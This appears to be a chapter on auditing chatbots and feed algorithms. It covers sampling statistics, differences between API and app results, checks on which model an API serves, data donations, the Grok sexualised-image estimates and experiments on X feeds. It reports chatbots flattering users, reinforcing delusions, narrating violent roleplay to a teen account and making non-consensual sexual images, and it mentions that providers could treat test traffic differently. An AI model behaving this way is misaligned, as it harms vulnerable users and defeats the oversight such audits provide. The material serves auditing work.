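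### A rate on the test set

When auditors choose the prompts, the failure rate describes those prompts, not the share of users who get a bad answer. In the EBU study, excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The same chatbots would have scored much better on a set with more questions like the second.

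To estimate the failure rate among users, an auditor would need to weight each type of conversation by how often it occurs:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of real conversations of type k × failure rate on type k)

A test can supply the failure rates. The shares have to come from the company's records or from users.

The weights can even determine whether a product appears to have improved. The Institute's hotline results varied widely by topic:

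| Topic of the prompt | Replies naming a hotline, before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Two test sets covering the same two of these topics in different proportions can show opposite trends, even when ChatGPT behaves identically in both cases. If 60 of 100 prompts are about depression and 40 about substance use, the share of replies naming a hotline falls from 39% to 25%. If 40 are about depression and 60 about substance use, the share rises from 28% to 36%.

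This may explain part of the dispute with OpenAI, which told Fried that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. If teenagers ask about drugs more often than the Institute's testers did, both findings could be correct. OpenAI's figure could also have risen because more teenagers were using ChatGPT or discussing a crisis. It would be more useful to know how often a hotline appeared when one was warranted, broken down by topic.

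A rate on a test set is still useful. OpenAI can use the Institute's table to decide where to look first, and the drop for depression is large enough to need an explanation whatever teenagers usually ask. The test set also doesn't have to resemble ordinary use when the concern is a rare but dangerous situation. Few conversations with ChatGPT involve a suicidal 13-year-old, so an auditor who sampled conversations at random might have to read many before finding one.

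### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a chatbot passes all 300 of an auditor's tests. Its true failure rate on such tests could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. Auditors commonly look for the largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

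If a chatbot passes all 300 tests, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. When no test fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A chatbot that refuses all of 50 requests for sexual roleplay could therefore still agree to as many as 6% of such requests.

Test conversations can easily miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that 300 tests all miss it is 0.9999^300, or about 97%. An auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, a fault that rare would occur more than 100,000 times a week.

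The same arithmetic applies to the missing parental alerts, counting alerts instead of failures. Thirteen accounts without an alert, the fewest that "more than a dozen" allows, would rule out a system that sends alerts in more than about 21% of such conversations. But an account linked too recently to receive alerts provides no evidence. If only five accounts had been linked for long enough, the system could be sending alerts up to 45% of the time. That rate would still be poor for a feature that parents might rely on, but much higher than zero.

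These figures hold only if the tests are independent, and often they aren't. Three hundred rewordings of one request may all pass or all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single test. The EBU's 2,709 answers respond to only 30 questions, so they support a narrower conclusion than answers to 2,709 different questions would.

Auditors are more likely to find a fault by searching for it deliberately than by sampling conversations at random. A fault that affects one ordinary conversation in 10,000 may appear in half of the conversations where a tester rephrases a refused request. However, a deliberate search is worse than random sampling at showing how often users encounter the fault.

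### When one failure is enough

A single authentic record can disprove a company's claim that its product never does something, however unusual the prompt. Under OpenAI's published rules, ChatGPT should not take part in first-person violent roleplay with under-18s, even if it is non-graphic. On a 17-year-old's account, a tester asked for a scene in which a father and daughter are at a carnival when a shooting starts. ChatGPT replied that it would keep the violence non-graphic, then narrated the scene as the father. One such reply shows that the protection can fail, but it doesn't show how often.

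Testers need to keep records that others can check, because the company may change the product before anyone can repeat the test. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, captions its screenshots with the date, the user's age as listed on the account and the main settings.

A single demonstration is also enough when the same action always has the same effect. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT starts each new chat in a tutoring mode by adding "@study" to the child's message. A child who deletes that word gets the ordinary chatbot, which completed every assignment in the Institute's tests. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility was intentional. The test disproves what a parent might assume from the name, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's help page, which accurately describes Study Hours as a choice of how new chats start.

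A promise can be worded so cautiously that no test could show it was broken. OpenAI tells teenagers that ChatGPT "may remind you to take a break when helpful". The Institute's testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts and saw two reminders, which is enough to satisfy that wording.

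## Whether a test reaches the product people use

The testers who posed as teenagers typed their messages into ChatGPT itself. Many auditors use an API instead, because it is much faster. API results apply to the app only if the two behave alike, and several recent studies have found that they often don't.

### Between the model and the screen

A chatbot app consists of a model and several layers of software around it. When someone types a question, the company's software may choose which model will answer, which is called routing. It adds hidden instructions, called the system prompt, that set the chatbot's tone and rules. It may also add notes saved from the user's earlier conversations or the results of a web search. Filters can then block or change the answer before the user sees it.

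Developers who use a model through an API write their own instructions, and the model usually has no memory or search unless they set these up. An API test may therefore be a good guide to a CV screener an employer has built on the same API, but it is a less certain guide to what ChatGPT tells a patient at home.

### The same questions by two routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of these layers in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the web app, five times each. The prompts came from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covering school subjects, common sense, expert knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

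The researchers tried to remove every difference except the route. They opened new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and switched off web search or, with Gemini, told the model not to use it. Their program waited until every session was ready and then submitted each prompt by both routes within seconds, so an update was unlikely to affect only one of them. They converted all the answers to plain text and graded them the same way.

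All seven systems scored lower in the app than through the API. The average gap in accuracy was 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The apps were also less consistent. Consistency here is the chance that two runs of a question are both right or both wrong. If a system answers a question correctly in four runs out of five, its consistency on that question is 60%, because six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree. Average consistency was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the app.

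Some of the individual gaps were much larger, and a few went the other way:

| System and benchmark | Score through the API | Score in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, avoiding sycophancy | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, science questions | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, avoiding social bias | 91.5% | 93.9% |

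The sycophancy benchmark uses pairs of posts about a personal conflict, with the writer in the right in one version and in the wrong in the other. A system fails if it takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku failed on 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app, so an auditor who tested only the API would have found about half the app's failure rate on the same posts.

Which system looked better also depended on whether it was tested through the API or in the app. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant on social bias through the API, but worse in the app. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and app rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order.

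The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated system prompts. This brought consistency close to the app's level but did not close the gap in accuracy, and sometimes made it much wider. On a common-sense benchmark, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.3% in the app and 88.3% through the API, but 63.0% through the API with the added prompt. The circulated prompts may have been outdated or incomplete, so these results don't rule out the app's actual system prompt as a cause of the gap.

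Settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words made no significant difference to accuracy. The amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons. But the researchers tried these settings on just two benchmarks, and the largest gaps were on other benchmarks.

The study doesn't identify the cause, because the companies don't reveal whether the app and the API run exactly the same version of a model. Less reasoning in the app is unlikely to fully explain GPT-5.4's drop from 94% to 75%, since the model still scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning switched off. The paper also compares the gap to downgrading by a full model version. This is misleading because the 4.5-point average difference between the two versions tested ignores which one scored higher, and the newer one scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks.

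A model can score higher or lower through the API than in the product, so auditors can't correct for the difference by subtracting a few points from every API score. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots endorse pseudo-science, with higher scores meaning more endorsement. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility in answers through the API than in the app.

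### Twenty turns with a deluded user

Benchmark questions are short, but a chatbot's behaviour may change as a conversation goes on. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes over 56 conversations of 20 turns each to study how ChatGPT responds to users drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories.

The researchers used 14 opening messages. In one, the user has slept for two hours and thinks the lifts in the building are responding to their thoughts. Others are about vaccines, UFOs or control of the weather. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, with instructions to be trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking. The researchers started four conversations from each opening message, testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 both through the API and in the app. Research assistants pasted the messages into the app by hand.

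Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four protective ones, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are the total strength per turn, averaged over the 14 conversations.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
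| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, but that result is much less certain. Its harmful scores differ by 0.31, with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.42, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in its protective scores is larger, but a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level either.

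Routing might explain part of the pattern. OpenAI had said it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that the API did this. Such a switch would make GPT-4o in the app behave more like GPT-5, as it did here, but it would not explain a gap between the two versions of GPT-5.

Conversation length mattered too. In the app, the two models referred users to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. A test that stopped after four turns would have made GPT-4o look safer.

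### How far the graders agreed

The two human graders often disagreed. The correlation between their scores for individual behaviours was 0.41, where 1 means the scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. Agreement was highest for referrals to help (0.68), which are easy to recognise, but poor for sycophancy (0.21) and almost absent for harmful advice (0.09).

Combining the behaviours into harmful and protective totals raised the correlation to 0.52. Graders often gave the same passage different labels, such as "harmful advice" and "delusion reinforcement". The totals in the table are therefore more reliable than the rows for individual behaviours, except perhaps the row for referrals.

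A bias shared by the graders could create a large gap between the app and the API, while random disagreement would only make the averages less precise. The assistants who ran the app conversations also graded them, so they knew which model they were using. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5 grade every conversation, and the main results stayed the same. But the study is small, and its simulated user was unusually willing to be led, so the scores don't show how often real users get such replies.

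### Health questions

The difference between testing through the API and in the app also depends on what the auditor measures. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions from an online medical service to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each through the API and three times in ChatGPT. With GPT-5.3, the app's answers were longer (377 words on average, compared with 268), and 76% of them included a request for more information, compared with 54% through the API. With GPT-5.4, the difference in requests for information reversed, to 52% in the app and 77% through the API.

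The researchers measured the overlap between the sources cited in two GPT-5.4 answers by dividing the number of web pages cited in both by the number of distinct pages cited in either. If two answers cite four pages each and share one, the overlap is one in seven, or 14%. An app answer and an API answer to the same question overlapped by 11% on average. But two answers from the app, or two from the API, overlapped by only about 17%, so an auditor who asked each question once could mistake ordinary variation for a difference between the app and the API.

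The medical content differed less. For GPT-5.3, the conditions, tests and treatments that answers added overlapped by 62% between answers from different routes and by 65% between answers from the same route. The levels of care that answers mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency department, did not differ significantly between routes. An API test might therefore give a fair idea of which levels of care ChatGPT mentions, but not of whether it asks a follow-up question. The study did not assess whether the advice was correct, and similar averages could hide a few answers that missed an emergency.

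Pu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health, a service inside the app that can draw on users' medical records. They selected it for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a sick child might not get the product an auditor tested.

### Each user's own chatbot

These studies turned memory off, as auditors usually do to keep tests comparable, but many users leave it on. The Youth AI Safety Institute suspected that even ChatGPT's parental alerts depended on an account's history.

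Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to ask their own chatbots 13 set questions and paste the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the questions repeatedly to the same models through the API. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers to a request for five companies the user might like, but in 35% of the answers from users' own chatbots. On a medical exam question with four options, the users' chatbots chose each option at least once.

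Users may want varied suggestions for companies, but varied answers to the exam question mean that some people got a wrong answer. The researchers had chosen exam questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary factual questions.

The users' chatbots differed from the API in their hidden instructions and other layers as well as in their memories, so personalisation is not the only possible cause. Asking the same questions in the app from accounts with no history would have helped to separate the effect of memory from that of the other differences. Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, only 800 finished, and some had trouble with the procedure. The researchers checked 50 of the participants' conversation links, and 18 were broken or led to the wrong question. Four of the other 32 contained earlier messages, although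 participants had been told to start afresh.

A cheaper option is to simulate users by adding an invented profile or someone else's old conversations to each API request. The invented profiles produced even more varied suggestions than the real users got. Auditors would therefore need to check their simulations against real accounts before using them to estimate what the public sees.

### Updates without a new name

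Even a test of the right product may soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with those from SpiralBench, which had run the same 14 openings through the same GPT-5 API endpoint in August. Harmful behaviours outscored protective ones by about ten to one in August, but protective behaviours led by a similar margin in October. GPT-5 graded the responses both times. Results for GPT-4o barely changed, which suggests that a change in the endpoint caused the reversal, not a difference in how the two teams ran the test.

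That endpoint's name ended in "latest", and OpenAI described it as pointing to whichever version ChatGPT was currently using. Other names carry a date and are supposed to keep pointing to the same version. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a code that OpenAI attaches to API responses to identify the configuration behind them. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, none of the names, including the dated ones, kept a sufficiently stable code. A new code doesn't necessarily mean new behaviour, because a configuration includes hardware and supporting software. But an auditor can't use the code to show that two tests reached the same system.

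Some APIs also return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these probabilities can reveal even a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints reachable in the study on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many companies' models, returned them.

### Checking which model an API serves

An API may not even run the advertised model. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a seller can save money by running a compressed version under the same name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the endpoints offering Meta's Llama models differed from the published model.

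Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare an API with a trusted copy of the model on the auditor's own computer:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API and collects one reply to each.
2. The trusted copy generates 100 replies to each prompt.
3. The auditor scores every reply by how predictable its words are. At each point in the reply, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens (words or parts of words) from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear.
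4. For each prompt, the auditor works out where the API's score falls among the 100 scores from the trusted copy.

The position in step 4 is:

r = (number of lower scores + u × number of tied scores) / 100

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the same model, its reply is just one more sample from that model, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a different model, the positions tend to bunch together. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the n positions, sorted from lowest to highest, are from an even spread:

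ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

With four prompts, evenly spread positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Positions of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of about 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61. With 100 prompts, a matching model's ω² would exceed 0.46 only about 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test 500 times on each of several commercial services. It detected a difference in 96% of trials for one company's version of Llama and 99% for another's. When they ran identical models on a different type of chip, it raised a false alarm in 6% to 9% of trials. The test reliably detected hidden instructions designed to remove a model's safeguards, but it mostly missed lightly compressed versions of two of the three models tested.

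A positive result shows a difference but doesn't establish its cause or the seller's intent. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes another test of this kind, cites experiments in which the supporting software changed the outputs of an unchanged model. The rank-based test also requires a copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. For these, they can compare current answers with an earlier baseline. As *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes, this comparison can detect a change but doesn't establish which model was there originally.

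A provider could also recognise test traffic and treat it differently from ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues used prompts from real conversations partly for this reason, but did not try their test against a provider that knew how it worked.

### What to record and what stays hidden

Since a product's name doesn't identify what an auditor tested, the record has to include the conditions of the test.

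| What to record | Details | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The time of every request, and any updates the company announced around then | Unannounced updates |
| Surface | App, website, API or reseller | Which model the routing chose, and whether the account was part of a company experiment |
| Account history | Age, country, subscription, saved memories and past conversations | How the software uses this information |
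| Settings | Model name, search, tools, reasoning level and any instructions the auditor added | The company's hidden instructions and the exact version of the model |

Pu and colleagues recorded most of this. They ran their main comparison from 1 to 22 April 2026, starting after an update to GPT-5.3 Instant and ending the day before GPT-5.5 came out. They also listed their settings for each route. However, they tested ChatGPT Health in August, and had only OpenAI's release notes to show that GPT-5.3 Instant had not changed since the main comparison.

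Auditors who need an API to run enough prompts can repeat a sample of them in the app, several times each, and report both results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that official evaluations should test the deployed app too, and warns that draft US guidelines will miss important differences if they rely on APIs and accuracy scores. If the two results differ, the auditor usually can't tell whether the hidden instructions, the routing or the model itself is responsible, because that requires changing one layer at a time, which only the company can do or allow.

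## Evidence from real users

Test accounts and test conversations show how a system treats invented users. To learn what real users see, auditors need records from those users or a system that posts its output publicly. If auditors can also change what some people see, they can measure how those people respond.

### Collecting what people saw

In a data donation, users give auditors records of what a system showed or told them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected such records from American users of X in 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of X's two feeds, one algorithmic and one chronological, to a file on their own computer. They then uploaded the file. The extension ran for 784 people at the start of the study and 599 at the end.

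Each person donated both feeds, so the researchers could compare the posts the algorithm chose for someone with those the same person would have seen in chronological order. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. Political activists supplied 21.5% of posts in the chronological feeds and 27.3% in the algorithmic ones.

Browser extensions miss what people see on their phones, and they don't catch everything on a computer either. Lam and colleagues, who used an extension to audit online advertising, visited 150 web pages, counted the advertisements by hand, and found that the extension had caught about 80% of them. Participants could also delete records before the researchers saw them. A quarter did, though most of those removed only a few.

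Some projects collect only bad cases. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, for instance, gathers YouTube users' reports of problematic videos. Such reports can reveal kinds of failure that no auditor had thought of, but they can't show how common a failure is, because users don't report videos they have no complaint about.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or without clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, so auditors could sample them without recruiting users.

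Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported two estimates. One came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center then applied that share to all 4.6 million images from the period:

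estimated total = 4.6 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million

Each image in the sample represents about 230 others. If the sample was random, the sampling error in the 65% share is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images. The relative error is much larger for rarer images. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children and scaled this up to 23,338, but given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

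Classification errors also matter more when the thing counted is rare. Software that wrongly flagged one image in 200 as showing a child would flag about 100 images in a sample of 20,000 that contained no children, so people need to check the results. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, covers another 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Software classified 2% of them as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and identified 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing.

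Conger and colleagues also reported an estimate by their own newspaper, The New York Times. It used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok had posted and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

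Two later audits found much lower shares. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated Bouchaud's measurement in mid-January. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled two million of Grok's public conversations in February and March and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image.

| Audit | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
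| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | A person in minimal clothing | 53% |
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | A person in minimal clothing | Under 10% |
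| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | A sexualised image of a real person that the user had explicitly requested | 3% |

The January figures of 41% and 65% are compatible, since the newspaper counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure. The fall to 3% is partly due to a narrower definition, because Fontana and colleagues excluded images that nobody had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise. The best evidence of a real drop comes from AI Forensics, which used the same description in both of its measurements. Between the two, X limited Grok image requests to paying users and then barred images of real people in revealing clothing. These figures cover only what Grok posted on X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website would still make far more explicit images, which researchers cannot count from public samples.

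X and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. *Elon Musk’s Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* reports that xAI sent a news agency an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". A week earlier, X had said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Neither statement included a competing figure.

### What the percentages leave open

The January estimates don't show how many people had consented. A user who asked for a picture of herself in a swimsuit would count towards the Center's 65%. Fontana and colleagues tried to separate such cases. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. In the other 1,469, the user referred to someone else, so the image was probably non-consensual. Without the 57, the estimate falls from 3.05% to 2.94%. But a user can lie about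 being the person shown, or have a friend's permission.

The percentage also depends on what the 1,526 cases are divided by. They make up 3.05% of the conversations in which Grok made an image, but only 0.07% of all the conversations sampled. They involved 839 users, or 4.2% of those who requested images, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. It would be wrong to say that "3% of Grok users" did this, because the 3.05% is a share of conversations.

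The researchers could not retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. Offending images seem more likely than others to be deleted. If all the missing images had been offending, the rate would have been 5.8% instead of 3%.

The sampling method may introduce another error. Ten accounts visited Grok's replies page at random times and collected the latest conversations, usually about 20 per visit. Visits returned as many conversations in quiet hours as in busy ones, so conversations from quiet hours were more likely to be sampled. If these requests made up a larger share of conversations in quiet hours, such as late at night, the estimate would be too high.

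An auditor can estimate a total from an observed count only if they know what share of the output they saw. Copyleaks, which makes AI detection software, found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream of images it observed, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The newspaper's estimate averages about 140 a minute over nine days. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Copyleaks described only its own stream, on the first day of the surge.

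One woman replied to an altered picture of herself, "Immediately delete this", and said she had not given permission. Like QTCinderella, the streamer whose likeness appeared in deepfakes, she had a grievance regardless of how viewers interpreted the picture. Fontana and colleagues report that 22.7% of the targets were private individuals, but this figure is uncertain because their model assigned people to the right public role only 52% of the time when they checked it.

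### How volunteers bias a sample

Sampling public posts requires no volunteers, but most systems show their output in private. Auditors then depend on people who agree to take part, and these people may differ from everyone else. The resulting error is:

bias = (1 − share who take part) × (average for participants − average for everyone else)

Suppose 12% of the users an auditor invites donate their feeds. Conservative posts make up 17% of the donated feeds and 22% of the other invited users' feeds. The auditor's estimate for everyone invited will be too low by 0.88 × 5, or 4.4 percentage points. A larger sample doesn't remove this error unless it brings in different kinds of people.

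People drop out at every stage. Lam and colleagues screened 5,600 people, and 1,310 signed up. They selected 600, with extra places for people who weren't white. Of these, 402 installed the software and 244 finished. The YouGov panel that Gauthier and colleagues used is larger and more varied, but only 599 of the 4,965 people who completed their final survey also ran the extension at that point.

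Auditors can give more weight to under-represented groups, such as older users, but only using traits they have recorded. Someone who refuses to install an extension for privacy reasons may have a different feed from someone of the same age and politics who agrees. Comparing two feeds for the same person is safer than relying on averages across volunteers. If volunteers follow unusually many news organisations, both their feeds will contain more news than other people's, but the difference between the two may still be fairly typical.

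### Swapping advertisements between strangers

Records of what people saw don't show what difference it made to them. Lam and colleagues therefore followed observation with an experiment, in order to test whether personalised advertising works as well as the industry assumes. They proceeded in four steps:

1. For a week, the browser extension recorded the advertisements that each participant received, without changing anything.
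2. Participants rated a collage of up to 40 of these advertisements for interest, from 1 (very uninterested) to 7 (very interested). They also rated up to 24 advertisements individually, including some that had gone to another participant, their randomly assigned partner.
3. For the second week, the extension replaced each participant's advertisements with ones collected from the partner.
4. Participants answered the same kinds of questions again.

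The extension collected 537,945 advertisements over the two weeks. Average interest in the collage was 3.89 when it showed people's own advertisements and 2.74 when it showed their partner's. Participants also felt better represented by their own advertisements (4.10 on average) than by their partner's (2.77). So targeting made advertisements more appealing, although interest in people's own advertisements was still slightly below the neutral point.

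After a week of seeing their partner's advertisements, participants rated their interest in them 16.9% higher than before, and their interest in their own 1.6% lower. Lam and colleagues conclude that much of the success of targeted advertising may come from familiarity, and they question whether advertisers need to collect so much personal data.

The results support the first idea better than the second. The score of 2.74 comes from the end of the second week, when people had had time to get used to their partner's advertisements, and it was still more than a point below the score for their own. The gap might have closed after a month, or the scores might have stopped improving. Participants also kept seeing their own advertisements on their phones, which may have weakened the effect of the swap.

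The evidence for the rise is tentative. The researchers found no significant overall change in interest between the two surveys, though their statistical model pooled ratings of people's own advertisements with ratings of their partner's. Averaging percentage changes can also produce an apparent rise when the mean rating is unchanged. If one person's rating goes from 2 to 3 and another's from 3 to 2, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average to about +8%. This can't fully explain the rise, because the ratings of people's own advertisements did not rise in the same way.

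Advertisers also care more about sales than about stated interest. The 244 participants clicked on 123 advertisements in two weeks, far too few to show whether targeting led anyone to buy more. Some people may also value targeting more than others. Interest fell further among women than among men after the swap, and Black participants had been the most interested in their own advertisements. Although only 30 participants were Black, Lam and colleagues warned, based on this pattern, against simply abolishing targeting for everyone.

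### Twitter's own comparison

Social media platforms can run larger experiments than any outsider. When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed. Four years later, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues compared these users with a sample of those who had the ranked feed (*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, 2021). Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, so this was not an outside audit, but it avoided volunteer bias and had a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts.

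They calculated amplification much as Morosini and colleagues later did, but used the share of users who saw a party's tweets instead of the share of posts in a feed. Amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the party's reach.

In six of seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Germany, the seventh, there was no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where the algorithm amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

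When the researchers looked at individual politicians, however, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's politicians may reach some of the same users. Suppose a party has two politicians who each reach 10 users on the chronological feed, with no overlap. Ranking doubles each politician's reach to 20, an amplification of 100%. If both now reach the same 20 users, the party's total reach is still 20. If they reach different users, it doubles to 40.

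The control group was also not fully isolated from the algorithm. Its members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had chosen to share, which probably made the two groups' feeds more alike. The researchers therefore expect their figures to understate the algorithm's effect. They measured who saw the tweets, not whether the tweets changed anyone's mind.

### Switching the feed on and off

Gauthier and colleagues measured attitudes without X's cooperation. X lets users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers could pay people to use one of them for about seven weeks. They assigned the feed at random, regardless of which one a participant had used before, which produced two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched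 it off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small for any one person but could matter across millions of users.

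Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Participants who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feed. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

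The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often white and more often university-educated than the rest. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to the other one. Also, only 89% of the people who ran the extension were on the feed they had agreed to use.

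Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party's supporters). Other effects may appear only at a larger scale. In a model from *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed made political debate as a whole less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly over the leading accounts they already followed. This effect is simulated, so it doesn't contradict the experiment's result for individuals.

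### Moving hostile posts up or down

Changing the whole feed alters many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. During the summer of the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and classified a post as hostile if it had at least four.

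After three days without any changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others for a week. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed as they were. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
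| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Effect on warmth, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Effect on anger while using X, out of 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

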